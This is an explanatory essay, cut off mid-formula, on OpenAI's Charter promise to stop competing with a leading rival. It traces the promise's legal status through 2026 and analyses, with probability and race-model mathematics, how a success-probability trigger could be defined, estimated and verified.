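# Probability-of-success thresholds as triggers for stopping competition between AI developers

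## The promise to stop competing, and the ideas needed to judge it

A success-probability threshold is a rule that an AI developer will stop competing with a rival once the rival's estimated chance of reaching a goal within a stated time passes a stated level. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave an example in its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018. The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested, as a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

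These sentences (the Charter clause) answer a worry that OpenAI stated just before them, that the late stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". An AI race is a contest in which being first is worth so much that each developer has a reason to skip whatever slows it down. Suppose two companies would both like another six months of testing before they build a more powerful system. A company that takes the six months may lose the lead to one that doesn't, so both may skip the testing even though each would prefer that both did it. If the second-place company drops out and helps the leader, the leader can do the testing without losing its lead, as long as nobody else is close behind. The clause deals only with OpenAI and one other project.

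OpenAI had entered the field partly to change who would win. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's turn to a for-profit structure, reproduces an email from the founding period whose writer thought that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. OpenAI expressed the same ambition in its Charter, writing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have the effect it wanted. This ambition can be reconciled with the promise to drop out because, near the top of the Charter, OpenAI undertakes to count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve an AGI that benefits everyone. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common limits on AI in an essay that still opposed "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner",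 as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

The promise applies only if the other project meets two conditions: it must be value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it must be close to building AGI. OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious." The probability figure applies only to the second condition, so the promise would not require OpenAI to do anything if a careless project had a 90 percent chance of building AGI next year.

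The commitment also doesn't fix the figure. OpenAI wrote that a typical condition "might be" this one, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. It could agree with a rival on a threshold of 80 percent within one year and still keep its promise. It is unclear from the wording whether failing to reach any agreement would break the promise.

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges a party to act once it is met. The promising company is the developer that has promised to stop competing, and the leading project is the rival whose chance of success someone has to estimate.

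### From the Charter to the 2026 principles

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gives a later account of the clause's purpose. Its signatories include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. They accept the stated worry about a race as the reason for the commitment, and they also conclude that in some circumstances OpenAI's mission might require it not to compete. This is advocacy written seven years after the Charter, so it deserves less weight than a memo from 2018 would, but it fits the Charter's sentence about helping others to reach the goal.

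The clause then nearly dropped out of OpenAI's structure. In December 2024 OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit, proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain points out that the proposal mentioned neither the Charter nor the promise to stand aside. OpenAI (2025) still cited the Charter as the statement of its mission in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, then made the Charter one of their conditions for not opposing the change. A lawyer in the Delaware office called it "one of the key concessions that we got".

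The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI has one sentence on the matter: the new corporation "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain read this as a duty to adopt the Charter, and therefore as a new commitment to stop competing and start assisting. That is a generous reading of "publish". The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and does not repeat the clause. Nor is editing the Charter among the listed changes for which OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain concede that the commitment would have to be in the corporation's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not there. The memorandum does have some force, since a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over it and neither side can end it alone. But a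 court would find it much easier to order OpenAI to keep the Charter online than to order it to help a competitor.

Another paragraph of the memorandum could matter more when the corporation's directors decide whether to stand aside for a rival. It requires them to consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, on "safety and security issues". The directors could therefore count shareholders' losses against standing aside only if that were an ordinary business decision rather than a safety issue. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security issues".

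On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five headings in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The Charter clause is absent. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the Charter clause in one respect, since the other efforts need not be ahead, but it includes no promise to stop competing, no duty to assist anyone, and no condition by which an outsider could tell that such a period had begun. The Charter clause is also unrelated to the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recorded that the Microsoft clause apparently ended on 27 April 2026.

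Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission as a withdrawal and wrote that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". This may be right, but it is inferred from the omission, since Altman neither mentions the Charter nor retracts anything in it. He does promise that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", so either the clause still stands or OpenAI dropped it without the promised explanation. By June, OpenAI (2026) was citing the newer list, writing in its public policy agenda that the five principles guide its work.

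Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, which came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, did not settle whether OpenAI must stand aside for a rival, because the dispute, as reported, was about a different promise. Musk claimed that his co-founders had betrayed OpenAI's "charitable charter" by running it for profit (Local News Matters, 2026). "Charter" there means the organisation's nonprofit purpose, not the 2018 document. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. An advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

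Meanwhile, the old page with OpenAI's Charter stayed up. A copy from August 2026 has the clause in full, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. They said OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regards the obligation, and asked the company to use its forthcoming first annual report on its mission to confirm the commitment and describe any preparations to carry it out.

The clause's current status is unclear. OpenAI was still displaying it in September 2026, as an agreement with a state government requires, but its chief executive's newer list of principles leaves it out.

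### What a probability forecast claims

The example in the Charter is a forecast, a judgement of how strongly the evidence favours an outcome. Someone who thinks a project has a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years should, for instance, prefer winning a prize if the project succeeds in that time to winning the same prize if a coin lands heads. If the project then fails, the forecaster has not necessarily made a mistake, because events with a 60 percent chance of happening fail to happen about four times in ten.

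A long run of forecasts is easier to fault than a single forecast because it can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about half of the events given a 50 percent chance should occur. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 ambitious technical projects, over the years, a 60 percent chance each of succeeding within two years. If 12 succeed, the forecaster is well calibrated. If only 6 do, the success rate is 30 percent, and a company that had promised to stop competing whenever the forecast was above 50 percent would have stopped 20 times because of forecasts twice as high as they should have been.

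A company that plans to give up its own work because of a forecast needs a forecaster who is well calibrated and can also tell likely successes from likely failures. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the same 20 projects a 60 percent chance, and 12 succeed. A second forecaster gives ten of them 90 percent, of which nine succeed, and the other ten 30 percent, of which three succeed. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. But the first sets off the trigger for all 20 projects, and 8 of them fail. The second sets it off for only ten, of which one fails, but misses three successes.

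There may be only a few AGI projects to check forecasts against, or only one. Nobody will be able to collect 20 projects that were each given a 60 percent chance of building AGI and count how many did. People have to judge forecasters by their record on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

Even a precise probability is hard to judge if the event it refers to is vague. In December 2018, the year of OpenAI's Charter, Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI had a zero-percent probability of mattering against competitors like Google's DeepMind unless it changed wholesale. Altman testified that the email was "burned into my memory" (Quartz, 2026). A single success would refute a forecast of zero, and by the time of the trial OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU. Yet Musk could still defend what he wrote, because OpenAI's launch of a commercial subsidiary in 2019 might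 count as the wholesale change, and there is no agreed test of whether a company "matters".

### The chance of success and the chance of harm

Developers also use thresholds that concern harm, which differ from the kind in the Charter. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for models with dangerous abilities. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When a model meets this threshold, OpenAI must put stronger safeguards on it. Meeting the threshold doesn't show who is close to AGI or give OpenAI a reason to help a competitor.

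A limit can also apply directly to the probability of harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that Altman said no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, this sets a threshold of zero, which probably no developer of powerful AI could honestly claim to meet, though it is clear enough as a statement of attitude. On either reading it is about the risk of harm, whereas the Charter's example is about a project's chance of success.

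A project's chance of building AGI can differ from its chance of causing a disaster. A careful project might have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and a small chance of causing a disaster, and the Charter clause would have OpenAI help it. A developer nowhere near AGI can still make a dangerous model, such as one that is good at breaking into computers. A reckless front-runner would have a high chance of both building AGI and causing a disaster. This is the race that ought to frighten people most, but the clause wouldn't require OpenAI to stop competing or to help, because the project fails the condition about values. A success-probability threshold is therefore at best a partial answer to the worry that prompted it.

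### Define, estimate, verify

For the clause to work, someone has to define its trigger. "Success" could mean building any AGI or only a safe one, the two years need a starting date, and someone has to decide whether a rival is value-aligned.

Someone has to estimate the probability. The people who know most about the leading project work for it and would gain from the help. The company that made the promise has its own experts, but if they put the probability above 50 percent, their company would have to stop competing.

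Someone outside the leading project also has to verify the estimate, which will rest on results that the project has commercial and security reasons to keep private. OpenAI anticipated part of this difficulty in the same Charter, writing in 2018 that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future.

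## Turning "a better-than-even chance of success" into a question that can be settled

Forecasters give their questions resolution criteria, the rules for judging later whether the event happened. OpenAI's example has none. Writing them would require specifying at least seven things: what event counts as success, which project has to achieve it, when the two years start and whether they roll forward, what the forecast assumes about rivals, whose estimate counts, what evidence the estimator may use, and what counts as reaching the threshold. Each can reasonably be specified in more than one way, and the choice can determine whether OpenAI has to stop competing.

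### What has to happen, and who has to do it

Under the Charter's definition, AGI has to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but "most" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of what employers pay in wages. If manual work counts, a system that beats people at every desk job might still fall short. Suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of building, within two years, software that passes the professional tests for most occupations, but only a 30 percent chance of building software that could take over those jobs. Both are fair readings of "outperform", but the rival has a better-than-even chance of success only under the first.

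This ambiguity already affects the clause. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying of AGI when OpenAI launched Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there". The newsletter objected that the launch materials had strong scores in mathematics and computer security but none on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. It conceded that a high GDPval score wouldn't prove AGI either, because the test uses one-off tasks rather than jobs held for months. OpenAI's promise applies to a project that comes close to AGI "before we do". If Brockman is right, OpenAI got there first and no rival can trigger the promise. A rival still could if Astra doesn't meet the Charter's definition of AGI.

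People at OpenAI have used other definitions of AGI since April 2018, when, according to Willison, the Charter was first published. The newsletter enlightenedspectator quotes Altman writing in February 2023 of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Tech Trenches cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. The profit definition would be the easiest to settle, because accountants could check it. But a very popular product might earn that much without outperforming people at most kinds of work, and a project that gave its AGI away would never earn it.

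Success might also have to include safety, since OpenAI described its goal in the Charter as "safe and beneficial AGI". That requirement could greatly lower the estimated chance of success. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's main example, companies racing at full speed get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe before the end. Gan took both numbers from a published scenario and presents them as illustrations. On those numbers, companies at the start of the period are certain to finish within two years if catastrophe is ignored, but have only a 25 percent chance of finishing safely.

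The second blank is the project, which the Charter mentions in the singular. Suppose three rivals qualify, and each independently has a 25 percent chance of success within two years. Each is well below the threshold, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. If the trigger is a named project's chance of success, OpenAI keeps competing. If it is the chance that at least one qualifying project succeeds, OpenAI has to stop and choose which of the three to help, even though each will probably fail. That makes the named-project reading more practical, though it would let OpenAI keep racing in a crowded field where at least one rival was likely to succeed soon.

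### The two years

To calculate with a two-year chance, it helps to turn it into a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a project's hazard rate is a constant *h* per year. Divide the two years into *n* short steps. The project gets through one step without succeeding with a probability of about 1 − 2*h*/*n*, and through all of them with a probability of about (1 − 2*h*/*n*)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter this approaches exp(−2*h*), so

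chance of success within two years = 1 − exp(−2*h*).

The chance of success within two years is one half when exp(−2*h*) = 1/2, which gives *h* = (ln 2)/2, or 0.347 a year. The chance of success in any one year is then 1 − exp(−0.347), or about 29 percent. A rival could therefore meet OpenAI's condition even though it was more likely than not to fail in each of the two years considered on its own.

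The assumption is standard in economics. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces it to patent-race models from 1979 and 1980, in which each firm's success arrives at random and spending more on research shortens the expected wait. The paper also considers races with a deadline, after which an invention earns nothing. The Charter's two years only describe how close the rival has to be. They are not such a deadline, since AGI would matter just as much in the twenty-fifth month as in the twenty-fourth.

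It is still unclear whether the two years are a fixed period or start again with each new estimate. Suppose a project with *h* = 0.40 has a 55 percent chance of success within two years, and at the start of 2027 it agrees with OpenAI to ask about success by the end of 2028. If a year passes without success, only one year remains, and the chance falls to 1 − exp(−0.40), or 33 percent, which is too low to set off the trigger. If they instead ask about the two years following each new estimate, the chance at the start of 2028 is still 55 percent, which is high enough.

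A rolling window fits the phrase "the next two years" better and avoids the odd result that a rival seems further from AGI only because a date is approaching. But it can keep a company from competing for a long time. With *h* = 0.40, the chance that the project still hasn't succeeded after four years is exp(−1.6), or 20 percent, and the forecast would have been above half throughout.

The constant rate is also only a simplifying assumption. When the rate changes, the chance of success depends on the total hazard over the period, so a project with a rate of 0.1 in the first year and 0.6 in the second has the same 50 percent chance over two years as a project with a rate of 0.35 in both. But if neither succeeds in the first year, the accelerating project has a 45 percent chance of success in the second and the steady one has a 30 percent chance. AI development may well resemble the accelerating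 case more closely. In Gan's 18-month example, AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and companies take about 15 months to get halfway along his scale of capability and only three more to finish.

### What the forecast assumes about rivals

Suppose OpenAI and one rival are equally good, each with *h* = 0.35, and that they succeed or fail independently. There are three reasonable answers to the question of how likely the rival is to succeed in the next two years.

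Considered alone, the rival's chance of success is 1 − exp(−0.7), or 50.3 percent. This includes cases in which the rival succeeds after OpenAI does.

Each of the two companies has a probability of exp(−0.7) of not succeeding within two years. The probability that both fail is exp(−0.7) × exp(−0.7) = exp(−1.4), or 24.7 percent, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 75.3 percent.

The rival is first if it succeeds at some moment *t* when neither company has succeeded yet. The chance that neither has succeeded by *t* is exp(−2*ht*), and the rival's rate of success at that moment is *h*. Adding up *h* exp(−2*ht*) from *t* = 0 to *t* = 2 gives ½(1 − exp(−4*h*)), which is half of 75.3 percent, or 37.7 percent. The factor of ½ arises because two equal companies are equally likely to be first.

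| Question about the next two years | Formula | Result with *h* = 0.35 | Does OpenAI have to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rival succeed, whether or not it is first? | 1 − exp(−2*h*) | 50% | Yes, barely |
| Is the rival the first to succeed? | ½(1 − exp(−4*h*)) | 38% | No |
| Does anyone succeed? | 1 − exp(−4*h*) | 75% | Yes |

With *h* = 0.34, the first figure drops to 49 percent and OpenAI carries on competing, even though the rival's chance of success in any one year has changed by less than one percentage point. It is doubtful that anyone could estimate AGI progress that precisely.

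If success means being first, a rival that is only OpenAI's equal can never meet the trigger, because its chance can't exceed one half, however close both companies are to AGI. With unequal rates *a* for the rival and *b* for OpenAI, the rival's chance of being first within two years is *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − exp(−2(*a* + *b*))). If OpenAI's rate stays at 0.35, the rival needs a rate of about 0.53 to reach 50 percent. That rate would give it roughly a 65 percent chance of reaching AGI within two years, regardless of who is first. This reading would therefore leave two evenly matched companies racing until one of them reached AGI, which is the situation OpenAI said it feared.

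Asking whether any company will succeed has the opposite fault. The chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50 percent when two companies each have a 29 percent chance, or when five each have a 13 percent chance. This combined chance measures how urgent the race is, but it isn't evidence that the particular company OpenAI would be helping is close.

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they estimate a patient's chance of relapse, because the patient may first die of something else, an event they call a competing risk. *Statistical models versus machine learning for competing risks* gives the general formula behind the table's last row, in which the chance of escaping every cause is the exponential of minus the sum of their hazards. The chance of being first corresponds to the cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as the probability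 of having the event by a given time without having had a competing one. A common mistake is to report the chance of relapse without accounting for the other risks. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, such a figure describes "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist".

The comparison is imperfect because a patient who has died can't relapse, but a company can still build AGI after a competitor has done so, unless the winner or a government prevents it. If coming second is possible, the 50 percent in the example is the company's actual chance of building AGI, made up of about 38 points for coming first and 13 for coming second (with rounding). If the winner would shut everyone else out, the company's chance is only about 38 percent.

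The example also assumes that the two companies' chances of success are independent, which is doubtful because they use similar methods and buy similar chips. If both needed the same discovery and would succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 50 percent rather than 75 percent.

If both companies make the promise, then on the first reading in the table, each would have to stop competing and start assisting the other. They would also need a rule for ties.

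### Whose number, from what evidence

Suppose that five qualified people estimate the rival's chance at 30, 40, 45, 70 and 80 percent. The median, or middle estimate, is 45 percent, and the average is 53. People use both methods to combine forecasts, but here OpenAI would continue under the median and stop under the average. Relying on one person's estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing the person who said 40 or the person who said 70 would determine in advance whether OpenAI stops.

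The estimators' access to evidence can matter as much as their judgement. Suppose an outsider who has read everything public puts the rival's chance of success within two years at 35 percent. The rival has also finished an unpublished training run, and its result is three times as likely if the company will succeed in that time as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, from 35:65 to 105:65, which raises the chance to 62 percent. OpenAI would therefore stop competing if the rule admitted confidential results, but not if it admitted only public evidence.

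If the rule is to use public evidence, anyone can check the estimate, but the company concerned has selected much of that evidence, and it can have awkward gaps, such as the missing GDPval score. Confidential evidence is better, but outsiders have to trust whoever saw it. A trigger based on measurements instead of forecasts would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed common limits, favours limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". An examiner could in principle test that on an existing system without predicting anything, though the test wouldn't show which company was going to reach AGI.

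Even with a numerical estimate, the agreed rule has to specify whether one reading above 50 percent is enough to trigger a stop, because estimates can change even when nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rival's annual hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, because nobody knows whether its new method works. The chance of success within two years is then the average of 18 and 83 percent, or 51 percent, and OpenAI has to stop if one reading is enough. If a year passes without success, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the low rate to 69 percent, and the chance of success in the following two years drops to 38 percent. A rule that required two consecutive annual estimates above 50 percent would never have triggered a stop. Such a rule protects against false alarms, as triggers in other fields often do, but it delays any stop by a year, and OpenAI might not have that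 long.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

If the estimate passes one half, OpenAI stops competing and starts assisting, which changes the chance being estimated. In the two-project example, if OpenAI stops but gives no help, the rival's chance of being first rises from 38 to 50 percent because it has no competitor left. The chance that anyone succeeds falls from 75 to 50 percent, so the probability is now 50 percent under all three readings. If OpenAI's staff and computers also raise the rival's hazard rate by half, to 0.525, the probability becomes 65 percent.

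Statisticians call a forecast performative when making it can influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a fixed point as a prediction that still matches the expert's beliefs after the expert has made it. In the notation of *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a forecast *F* of an outcome *Y* is correct if *F* = P(*Y* | do(*F*)), where "do(*F*)" means issuing the forecast. With a trigger at 50 percent, there can be two fixed points or none.

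Suppose a rival has *h* = 0.30, and OpenAI's help would raise this to 0.40. The rival's chance of success is 45 percent without help and 55 percent with it. OpenAI would keep competing if the forecaster announced 45 percent and would help if the forecaster announced 55 percent, so either forecast would be correct. The forecaster can therefore honestly announce either number, and in effect decides what OpenAI will do by choosing one.

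Stopping might also slow the rival down, since OpenAI offered to stand aside so that the leading project would have time for safety precautions. Suppose the rival has a 55 percent chance of success within two years if it is racing, but only a 45 percent chance if OpenAI stops and gives it time to test its systems properly. No forecast can then be correct. Any forecast above 50 percent leads OpenAI to stop, which lowers the true chance to 45 percent, and any forecast at or below 50 percent leads OpenAI to continue, which keeps the true chance at 55 percent.

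The economic models give some reason to expect an effect of this kind, possibly a much bigger one. In Gan's example, the takeoff period lasts 18 months when three companies race and 69 months under a common rule on research, so it could end well inside a two-year window or far outside it. That comparison overstates what a single company could achieve, because Gan finds that when one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and finds that, at a certain level of danger, one firm's visible decision to stop leads the other to stop at once. (Both models use the hazard of a disaster, not of success, so their rates can't go into the formulas above.) A company that stands aside for a rival may therefore make the rival less likely to build AGI soon. That could be a good outcome, but a forecast of success that ignored it would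 be wrong.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* recommends making a separate forecast for each possible action, as climate scientists do when they project temperatures under different air pollution scenarios. For the Charter clause, this means one estimate of the rival's chance of success if OpenAI keeps competing and another if OpenAI stops and assists. The agreement then has to specify which estimate the threshold applies to.

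The project's unassisted chance of success is the better choice for the trigger. OpenAI referred to a project that "comes close to building AGI before we do", which describes a rival that gets close while OpenAI is still competing. If the assisted chance counted, a strong enough helper could raise almost any project above 50 percent. A company with a rate of 0.20 has a 33 percent chance on its own. If OpenAI could double that rate, the chance would be 55 percent, and OpenAI would have to give up its own work for a company that was not close to AGI. The assisted chance is still useful for judging what the assistance would accomplish.

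Only one of the two conditional forecasts can ever be tested. If the estimate sets off the trigger, OpenAI stops, and nobody finds out what would have happened had it gone on. OpenAI could later check only the forecasts at or below 50 percent, where it did not stop. A forecaster might build up an excellent record on these and still be badly wrong about the estimates above 50 percent. The usual rewards for accuracy don't solve the problem when a forecaster gives a single number that affects the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the forecaster then generally gets the best expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. In their simulations of a simple case, the error was often more than 5 to 10 percent. An error of about that size is enough to change the verdict in the examples here.

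A fully specified question might read, "If OpenAI continues its own work and gives the named company no help, what is the chance that the company will, within two years of today, have a system that passes agreed trials in jobs accounting for more than half of all wages?" To meet the threshold, the median estimate from seven named forecasters who have seen the company's unpublished results must be above 50 percent in two successive quarters. One could object to every part of this, but people who disagreed about the answer would be answering the same question.

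### The argument that OpenAI had already met its condition

*Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* appeared on the mlumiste blog in March 2026. According to daily.dev's summary, the essay argues that OpenAI had met its own triggering condition and should stop competing, because Altman's public predictions had moved closer, putting AGI roughly two years away, and OpenAI's main GPT models trailed those of Anthropic and Google on a chatbot leaderboard.

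The essay specifies most of the undefined terms, some only implicitly. The event is AGI in whatever sense Altman meant when he gave his dates, the project is whichever company leads the leaderboard, and the window is the two years from the time of writing. The estimate is Altman's, the evidence is public, and a single reading above the threshold is enough. The essay doesn't distinguish between a future in which OpenAI competes and one in which it assists. Altman was presumably predicting a future in which OpenAI carried on, so it is natural to assume that OpenAI competes.

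Choosing Altman as the estimator was shrewd, because OpenAI can't easily dismiss its own chief executive as ill-informed or biased in favour of a competitor. His dates may be too early, since saying that AGI is near helps him raise money and recruit staff, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to make that objection.

The inference is flawed where it turns a date into a probability, because the result depends on what "roughly two years" means. If it is Altman's median, the chance of AGI within two years is 50 percent, which is even, not better than even. If it is his average waiting time and the hazard rate is constant, then *h* = 0.5 and the chance is 63 percent. If it is the earliest date he finds plausible, the chance is well below half.

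Moving from AGI in general to a particular rival creates more problems. A prediction that AGI is two years away most naturally means that someone will build it by then. If the chance of this is 50 percent and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are equally likely to succeed, each company has a 21 percent chance on its own and a 17 percent chance of being first. A rival that was ahead would have a higher chance, but not above 50 percent, because no single company can be more likely to succeed than the whole field.

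A better version of the argument supposes that Altman meant OpenAI itself would probably build AGI within two years. If Anthropic or Google was ahead of OpenAI, its chance of doing so should have been at least as good, which would have met the trigger on the plain reading, where the rival needn't come first. But this assumes that the leaderboard shows who is closest to AGI, which is doubtful. A leaderboard compares chatbots that the public can already use, and companies may be far ahead or behind in research they haven't released. A small lead in a finished product is therefore weak evidence about who will first automate most economically valuable work.

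Even then, two of the Charter's requirements would remain. The rival would have to be value-aligned and safety-conscious, which a chatbot ranking doesn't measure. OpenAI would also have to agree terms with the rival, so meeting the Charter's example figure would have given OpenAI a strong reason to open negotiations but would not have immediately put it in breach.

The essay showed that OpenAI's chief executive was predicting AGI on a timeline close to the Charter's two years while rivals' products ranked above OpenAI's. It didn't show that OpenAI had to stop competing, but a company that took the clause seriously would then have explained which rival it was watching and what probability it had in mind.

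## What mathematical models of races imply for a stopping rule

A hazard rate treats a company's speed as given, but a company can often go faster by testing less. How much testing it will skip depends partly on how close it thinks its rivals are, and a trigger like the one in the Charter requires somebody to find out how close they are. Several economists and political scientists have modelled this tradeoff between speed and testing, and they disagree about whether competition is safer when companies know each other's progress.

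### Trading safety for speed

The simplest model of a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called "enmity", ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

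Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*.

This is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 20 percent for a lead of 0.8 and 90 percent for a lead of 0.1.

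Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. Putting two teams into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, large differences in capability (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
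| Lower enmity, small differences in capability (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor the other team's. Compared with knowing only their own, knowing both raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, even two strong teams cut corners if they are equally capable.

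Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be. A credible forecast that a project will probably succeed within two years would end that ignorance. If an estimator tells OpenAI that a rival is slightly ahead, the news could cause the corner-cutting that the Charter clause is meant to prevent.

However, teams in this model can't drop out. To see what would happen if they could, suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, with *e* = 1. The leader's safety is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If the second team keeps a promise to stop, the leader is 0.6 ahead of its nearest competitor and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If the second team's help also raises the leader's capability to 1.2, the chance falls to 20 percent. But if the third team's capability is 0.85 instead of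 0.4, the second team's stopping without helping only reduces the chance from 90 to 85 percent.

The Charter's condition depends on how close a rival is to AGI, but in the model the danger comes from how close the competitors are to each other. If a rival is a year from AGI and OpenAI is five years behind it, the rival can already be careful without losing the race, and OpenAI's departure makes little difference to safety.

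### Adding luck

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

They call *m* the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time if *m* = 1, 73 percent if *m* = 10 and 99 percent if *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

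When luck matters a lot, skimping on safety raises a state's chance of winning only slightly, so states do less of it. This reduces the danger most when two evenly matched states know that they are evenly matched, which is the case where public information increased the danger in the earlier model. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

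This is a problem for a trigger that goes off late, because they expect races to become more decisive as the technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it was putting speed ahead of safety. A project with a better-than-even chance of success in two years seems much closer to the bomb work of 1942 than to that of 1939.

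Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical cases in which accurate information could calm or intensify a race. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, so it built them in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik gave the Americans accurate information about a close rival, and they sped up. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because there is only one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and the risk in the missile case was a bigger arsenal rather than skipped safety checks.

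### What monitoring does when the rival is close

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the end of a race between two players, when the question is whether to deploy AGI now. Let *V* be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are

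first to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

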